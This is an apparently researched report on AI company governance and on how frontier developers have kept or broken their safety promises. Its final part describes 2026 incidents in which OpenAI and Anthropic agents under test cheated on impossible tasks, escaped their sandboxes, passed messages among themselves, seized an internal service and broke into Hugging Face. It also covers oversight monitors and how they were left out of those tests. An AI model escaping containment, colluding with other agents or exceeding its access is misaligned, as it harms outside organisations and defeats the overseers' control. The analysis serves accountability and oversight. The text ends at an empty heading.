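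Real companies may do worse than this, because their mistakes aren't random. The company that builds the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout adds that founders of technology start-ups tend to be more optimistic and overconfident than other people, and that their investors reward them for taking big risks. In most businesses, such people learn from their mistakes, but when disasters are rare, founders can be badly wrong for years and take the lack of accidents as proof that they were right.

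Companies could reduce these dangers by sharing what they know and agreeing not to release a model that any of them considers too dangerous. They already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is far from able to police its members. Competition law also makes some agreements between rivals risky.

The argument from speed is also less convincing than it looks, because a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them. Anthropic, for example, loosened its pause pledge. Governments or insurers can also use experts and still make the final decision themselves. American Nuclear Insurers employs its own nuclear engineers to inspect the plants it insures. The companies' knowledge is therefore a good reason to let them write much of the technical detail, but a much weaker reason to let them alone judge whether they have complied.

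### Boards that investors cannot fire

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board and the board hires the chief executive. If the chief executive gives up too much profit for safety, the shareholders can replace the board. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to weaken that threat.

Both businesses are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), explains that the board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This protects directors legally if they put safety first, but rarely forces them to. If directors strike the balance badly, only shareholders can sue, and only if they own at least 2% of the company or, once it is on a stock exchange, shares worth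 at least $2 million. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form does not by itself make directors accountable to the public, and presents the Trust as the company's solution.

The Trust should have five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees could at first choose one of the company's five directors, then two and later three as time passed and the company raised money. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. The board could, and the directors they choose now form a majority of it.

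The trustees have used their power to appoint directors, including Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, whose appointment Anthropic announced. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that he and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. These appointments show that the Trust can fill board seats, but they don't show whether its directors would stop a profitable release.

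Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use it, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Before Anthropic published these details, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. The prospectus makes it clearer who could do so. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than AI safety.

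Some way of overruling the trustees is probably sensible, because five people who answer to nobody could also do a lot of damage. The founders may be the best people to hold that power, given how long they have worried about AI. But the public would then have to trust the founders, and the Trust would be most useful if the founders turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation can appoint and remove all the directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. On paper, these safeguards are stronger than any at Anthropic, though OpenAI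 accepted those terms because it needed the attorneys general not to oppose the reorganisation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (terms of October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the directors?** | The Trust chooses a majority; the founders have the most say over the rest | The Foundation chooses all of them |
| **Who chooses the overseers?** | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The Foundation's own board |
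| **Do the overseers gain if the company does well?** | The trustees have no financial stake | The Foundation owned about 26% of the business |
| **Can they stop a release?** | Only through the directors they choose | Yes, through the Foundation's safety committee |

At the time of the reorganisation, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The Foundation also relies on its stake in the business to pay for its charitable work, so it too could lose money if the safety committee blocked a release.

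OpenAI's earlier non-profit board used its greatest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute was not clearly about safety, and the board explained itself badly. But the directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and that right made no difference once the staff refused to accept the decision. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff and founders could reverse such a decision without threatening to leave.

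Stock market listings put new pressure on AI companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, according to extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026), and Anthropic followed in November. Ordinary investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders, and the company warned them that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. A listed company must also publish far more about itself, and investors can sue if it misleads them.

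But even without votes, investors can put pressure on a company that needs their money. Anthropic had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to an updated version of the prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter, when it took in $17 billion and made an operating loss. It kept about $117 billion from selling shares, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), or about an eighth of the promised spending. Some of the buyers were its own suppliers. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance it, bought about $1 billion of shares, and Google bought about $10 billion.

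A long pause would therefore alarm Anthropic's suppliers and lenders as well as its shareholders, and the founders' votes can't release the company from what it owes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that competition could draw it away from its mission. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, because it wants the whole industry to slow down together. The founders' votes and the Trust give Anthropic useful protection from impatient shareholders, but not from its competitors.

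### When industries policed themselves

If being careful alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, perhaps the whole industry can agree to be careful. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writes that self-regulation has worked in many industries but has a mixed record in technology. The chemical industry made one of the best-studied attempts. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared a backlash from the public and Congress. In the late 1980s their trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and detailed codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Every member had to sign up. But for years nobody from outside checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

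*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. King and Lenox took the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted them by how harmful each chemical was, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to join. After the programme began, members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

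Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later also found that members polluted about 16% more than comparable non-members. But in a companion study, they found that the programme sharply reduced accidents. A plausible explanation is that companies kept the part of the promise that was in their own interest, since an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the pollution drifts onto its neighbours.

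Frontier developers could easily repeat this pattern. They would probably cooperate well against theft of their models, and less well against dangers that fall mainly on strangers. But there are only a handful of them, so each can watch the others more closely than well over a hundred chemical companies could.

Meta tried a different approach with its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. Its members are outside experts, paid from a $130 million trust that Meta set up. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta has promised to obey. In 2021 users sent the board more than a million appeals. It published 20 decisions and overruled Meta in 14 of them, so its members were willing to disagree with the company that funded them.

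But the board can only make recommendations about Meta's general policies and has no say over how the company designs its products. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily but could not reverse the changes. Olson calls the board "largely toothless". Anthropic's Trust has much more power on paper because it chooses most of the directors. The Oversight Board is more like an outside evaluator that a developer invites to test a model and whose advice the developer can ignore.

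A government regulator with real power may not be enough either. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new aircraft is safe to fly, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, since they know the aircraft best. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. As Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA went from delegating 28 of 87 certification plans to delegating 79 of 91 by November 2016.

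Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had already launched a more efficient rival. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. During development, Boeing engineers gave a piece of flight-control software more power to push the nose down, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software, which could act on a reading from a single faulty sensor, contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A congressional committee later disclosed a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

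Delegation can work. The FAA had used it for decades while flying became very safe, and after the crashes Congress tightened the system without abolishing it. But Boeing, like a frontier AI developer, knew far more than its regulator, was racing a rival, and had its work checked by staff who depended on the company for their careers. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would be in much the same position as the FAA, but with less experience and a faster-changing technology to oversee.

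The best example of an industry policing itself comes from American nuclear power. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit every plant, grade it and recommend improvements. Joseph Rees described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the operators' fear that one bad plant could ruin them all. INPO kept its grades from the public but showed them to the chief executives together, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers.

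The operators added penalties to the embarrassment. They had formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. INPO could also turn to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can take away an operator's licence. Trout, drawing on Rees, describes how INPO forced out one company's two top executives by passing damaging information to the commission.

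The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and only about one a year by the mid-1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. The record is still impressive, and very different from Responsible Care's. Operators faced experts who could see through excuses, and a bad grade could lose them money and eventually their licence. Trout reports the view that a constant threat of stricter regulation keeps the arrangement working. Frontier developers now face that threat too, from the states and Congress.

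Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that helped INPO. It has few companies, a great deal of technical expertise and a public that could turn against all of them after one disaster. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s had local monopolies on selling electricity, so they lost no customers by telling each other what had gone wrong. An AI developer that shows its rivals a serious flaw may help them overtake it. The nuclear operators also set up INPO only after Three Mile Island, even though a 1975 law had already made them share the cost of a major accident at any plant. And INPO's most powerful threat would not work in American AI, because a developer doesn't need a licence that a regulator could take away.

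## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

AI companies have had no inspectors comparable to the nuclear industry's, and the governments that received their best-known safety promises sent nobody to check whether they were kept. Outside researchers have had to judge the record afterwards, mostly from what the companies publish about themselves. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments the weakest. He included them because they actually govern the most capable systems.

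### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration, which were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI was not among the signatories.

The companies promised to red-team their own models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. They promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also agreed to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study harm to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

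Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They looked for answers only in documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024, not in leaks or press reports. A company got a point only if these documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

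The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies that matter most for frontier AI did better than the rest, but none could show that it had done everything it had promised.

Protecting model weights was the weakest area. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this area as 17% in one place and 23% in another, depending on whether Palantir, a data analysis company, gets no marks or full marks. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored two-thirds, Google a third and Meta zero. Meta's score is less serious than it looks because the company was then letting anyone download the weights of its main models.

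A company can score zero because it broke its promise, or because it kept the promise but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight promises committed companies to publishing anything. Companies can also have good reason to keep security details private, since those details could help attackers. But for every question about the security of model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

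The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. Labelling AI-generated sound and images got the highest average, 92%, partly because half of the companies made no such content and passed automatically. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to the same government-run consortium, whether or not they gave it useful information. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms stops anyone from detecting abuse there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that contradicted it.

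The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies published what their models can do, but they would surely have done so anyway because it advertises their products. Only five published the results of safety tests, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a government body access to their models. This pattern looks rather like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members followed the parts that served their own interests.

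Some companies had already assessed themselves. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it publishes material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they took the promise to mean sharing more than what is already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done to meet it. They put much of the blame on how the promises were worded. Nobody can say how much "protecting children" is enough. The White House also gave no one the job of checking, whereas the accord of September 2026 at least provides for outside auditors.

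### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. They included xAI this time, as well as Mistral, from France, and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would say how much severe risk the company would tolerate and how it would keep the risk from its models below that level. If it couldn't do that for a model, it would not develop or release it.

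The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, seven of which signed in Seoul. The table shows when each of the seven first published a framework and gives the main comments from the Index's expert reviewers on the versions in force in mid-2026.

| Company | First framework | Reviewers' comments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | September 2023 | The most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and tiers of risk |
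| **OpenAI** | December 2023 | Executives can override the company's safety advisers |
| **Google DeepMind** | May 2024 | Sound on security levels; unclear who decides; no audit |
| **Meta** | February 2025 | Strong on how harm could come about; weak on chemical and biological risks |
| **xAI** | Draft in February 2025, final in August 2025 | Some useful thresholds; no defined decision-maker |
| **Mistral** | None | |
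| **Z.ai** | None | |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) had published frameworks before they signed the Seoul promise, so it did not prompt them. Anthropic (2026), explaining its own policy, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of its first version. Rivals may therefore have done more than governments to spread the practice. Meta published its framework days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline worked. xAI had a draft ready in time and promised to finish it within three months, but took about six. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

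In its framework, a company sets the levels at which abilities such as hacking or automating AI research become dangerous. But the Index's reviewers complained that companies rarely give these levels as numbers. If a company says only that a model must not "significantly" help a terrorist, outsiders can't easily tell when the model has reached that level.

Companies have been worst at keeping their promises to stop. According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are meaningful, but OpenAI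 decides whether it has met them.

It is hard to judge whether these four companies have broken the Seoul promise, because each set its own limits for tolerable risk and can change them and say that it still complies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the Index that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

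### Grades from a critic

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. They gave American school grades, judging each company against an absolute standard rather than against the others, and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

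| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C | D |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | C− | F |
| **Z.ai** | D | D− | D− | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | D− | D− | F |
| **xAI** | D | F | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | D | F | F | F |
| **Mistral** | not graded | F | F | F |

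"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. OpenAI's grade may not have dropped, because the Institute lists it as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The company's score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

The highest-graded companies have improved very little. The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment graded six companies in 2024, according to an article that a forum user reposted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta failed. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI got some of the worst grades possible in the third edition. Meta's grade has since risen slightly, while the other two companies' grades have fallen.

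The Index doesn't directly measure whether companies keep their promises. A company that made no promises could get a failing grade without breaking any, and the grades also cover lawsuits, military contracts and scores on safety tests. They also depend on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. The Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are true, and that it can't judge how well companies protect their model weights.

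The Institute isn't a neutral grader either. One indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's own questionnaire. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the Institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with its graders. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but several of the reviewers have also warned of extreme risks from AI for years, and a less worried panel might have given more Bs.

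The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. Wang and colleagues used strict yes-or-no questions and a different set of promises, and they also found OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, then Google, then Meta. However, both methods favour companies that publish a lot.

The reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review of the companies' safety tests, and some outside testers are paid by the developer whose model they test. Only OpenAI said how the timing of outside testing compared with use by its own staff, and it said that testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. A company can therefore keep a promise to test a model before release even if thousands of its employees use the model before outside testing is finished.

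### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge that had been at the centre of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy defined levels of capability and, for each level, the safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

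For more than two years Anthropic mostly kept to the policy, and doing so placed some burden on the company. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards for models that might help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. These included filters that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says it would not have developed them as far without the policy.

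Anthropic also changed its own rules, and it keeps a public log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). In its first year it ran one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It disclosed these lapses itself, then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the same month it activated the stricter safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop. Anthropic called this revision minor, and it may have been, but meeting the narrower standard is weaker evidence of a kept promise than meeting the original would have been.

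On 10 February 2026 Anthropic kept another promise by publishing a report on whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that contained this promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay until the risks are under control, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has its risks under control, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as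 safe as they are.

Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival. That is the most dangerous situation in the economic models of AI races, and the one in which the old pledge would have mattered most. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, keeps the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. It also found that it couldn't tell from tests whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't call them safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and stronger models exist by the time such trials end.

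A company might also be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged that stopping theft by the world's most capable spy agencies is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community. Meanwhile, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped.

Anthropic had never properly defined its highest safety levels. It points out that it could have cheated by defining them in a way that made compliance easy, then claiming to have kept its word. It rewrote the policy openly instead, and deserves some credit for that.

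Anthropic's critics reply that people had relied on the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change on the forum LessWrong, concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had made a commitment it could not undo, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that it was more than an impression. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often when he asked whether it had already broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward.

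Anthropic had always called the policy a living document that it would revise, which is a fair defence against the charge of deceit. But if a company may rewrite any part of a promise, including the part about stopping, the promise describes only what the company currently intends.

Another weakness of the argument about careless rivals is that it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Anthropic already had strong competitors then, and a promise to pause alone matters only if others might not pause. Anthropic also says in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge before any rival had forced it to choose, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept its promise. Withdrawing early did at least give the public fair warning, which breaking the pledge in the middle of a race would not have done.

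Since then Anthropic has met two of the goals in its new public safety plan and given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside reviews of its risk reports. It also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is, with or without a policy.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computers, and some missing reports

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and senior researcher Jan Leike led the team.

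Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing a fifth.

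The evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge comes from people who worked there or knew the work, some of them unhappy with the company. No outsider has seen the accounts. But a breach would be hard to excuse, because OpenAI promised only 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, and that fixed amount became easier to provide as the company grew. If it had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, it would still have owed 20 units in total, or 2% of the new supply even if it had handed them all over at once.

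Companies have also broken promises about safety reporting. Under the White House commitments, they were to publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without such a report. Google said the release was experimental and the model had passed internal safety tests, but within days it opened the model to every user of its chatbot. In mid-April, about three weeks after the release, it published a short report with few details about dangerous abilities. It published fuller results later.

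That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. The three-week delay was short, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone, but a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using a model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because the company did not consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks later. Since the 2023 commitments cover only "significant" releases, Google and OpenAI could argue that they had not broken them. xAI did not need that argument because it had never signed the commitments.

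### Bad faith, changed circumstances or competition?

A company acts in bad faith if it makes a promise it never means to keep. An honest company may also break a promise because events outside its control make it pointless or impossible to keep, or because keeping it would put the company behind its rivals. These problems need different remedies: inspectors for dishonest companies, flexible rules for changed circumstances, and, for competitive pressure, rules that bind every company at once.

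Bad faith is hard to prove without internal documents, and little of the evidence here points to it. A company that wanted only good publicity would not have built Anthropic's filters or given government testers access to its models. Mistral and Z.ai are the most suspicious cases, because they signed the commitments in Seoul and then published nothing, although a few people can write a basic framework in a few weeks. But neglect would explain this just as well as bad faith. At OpenAI, Sutskever presumably believed in the pledge to his own team, but it is unknown whether the people who allocated the chips ever did.

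Changed circumstances explain part of Anthropic's retreat. It learned only by trying that tests can't show clearly when a model becomes dangerous, and the American government turned away from AI safety rules in 2025. But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made its promise. Changed circumstances don't explain what happened to OpenAI's computing pledge, which became easier to keep over time, or why Google's report was late, since nothing prevented Google from writing up tests it said it had already run.

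Competition is the explanation for broken and weakened promises that best fits the evidence. Anthropic gave it as a reason, and OpenAI's safety framework takes rivals' conduct into account. Chips used for long-term safety research can't be used to train or run the next product. Competition would also explain why companies have kept the promises that put them at little disadvantage against rivals, such as publishing frameworks, and loosened the promise to stop. But much of this evidence comes from the companies, and blaming competitors is the most flattering excuse available to them. Competition also doesn't excuse Mistral, which published no framework while larger rivals did.

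If competition is the main reason companies break their safety promises, they should find it easier to keep promises that their rivals make too. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both made such a promise, to admit independent evaluators. By November, OpenAI had evaluators whom Zvi Mowshowitz described in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded".

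## How did the companies handle the break-ins of 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators after both discovered over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. These break-ins are better evidence about the companies than most of their promises, because staff had to choose between stopping a misbehaving model and continuing their work. The most detailed evidence is about OpenAI.

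### What happened, and who knew when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents in closed test environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. It had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. They obtained passwords and keys, some private data and four private collections of code.

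| Date in 2026 | Who | Event |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Its models breach three organisations during tests |
| Late May | OpenAI | A team notices an agent leaving messages for others, and unauthorised internet access |
| June | OpenAI | Its agents reach non-public data on Australian government websites, California alleges |
| 27 June | OpenAI | An alert leads staff to a hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
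| 5 July | OpenAI | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Its agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI | It links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | It tells the public |
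| 30 July | Anthropic | It discloses its three breaches |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Another model gets limited internet access during training |
| 25 September | OpenAI | It discloses that its agents misbehaved on US government websites over the summer |

Most of the dates for OpenAI come from its own accounts, mainly *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Australian case appears in a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

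Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI did, and reported it to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The agents had also attacked OpenAI, and on 19 July their activity inside its network set off an alert. OpenAI learned from the investigation that followed that the same agents had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. This prompt disclosure is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because Hugging Face would probably have identified OpenAI soon anyway. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue,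 as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The incidents on American government websites were milder, but the public heard about them later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that agents had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. At the Department of Education, agents found keys for retrieving government data but gathered only public information. Transluce, a non-profit lab that evaluates AI, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into one of the department's websites. OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI warned the agencies involved. The Commission said the agents had accessed nothing private, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

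Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to tell the public about its breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty tests to April, more than three months before the disclosure. Either Anthropic knew about some of the breaches and waited, which would be a failure of honesty, or it didn't notice them for a long time, which would be a failure of competence. It came forward nine days after OpenAI did, so OpenAI's case may have prompted it to check its own tests.

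Meta has also disclosed that its models accessed real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Many of these were presumably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but other developers' agents clearly ignore their limits too.

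### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The best was on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were exchanging messages and using an internal software service to move around the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The activity went on for another week, until it crashed the service.

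Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords, fixed what they could and told the software's maker about the flaw. Two days after the discovery, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and a day later agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. But one of its teams had seen the messages in May, and the staff who investigated in June saw them too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI largely agrees, and says some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

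OpenAI also had a tool that would probably have caught the agents. The company was already using AI systems to read other models' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. These monitors covered many of its major training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

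OpenAI had a good reason to remove the safeguards that stop a model from hacking, because it wanted to know how well the model could hack. That did not justify leaving the model unmonitored, since a monitor can raise an alarm without making the model less capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. That is a substantial expense, but OpenAI accepted it within weeks of the attack.

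### What the outside investigators could examine

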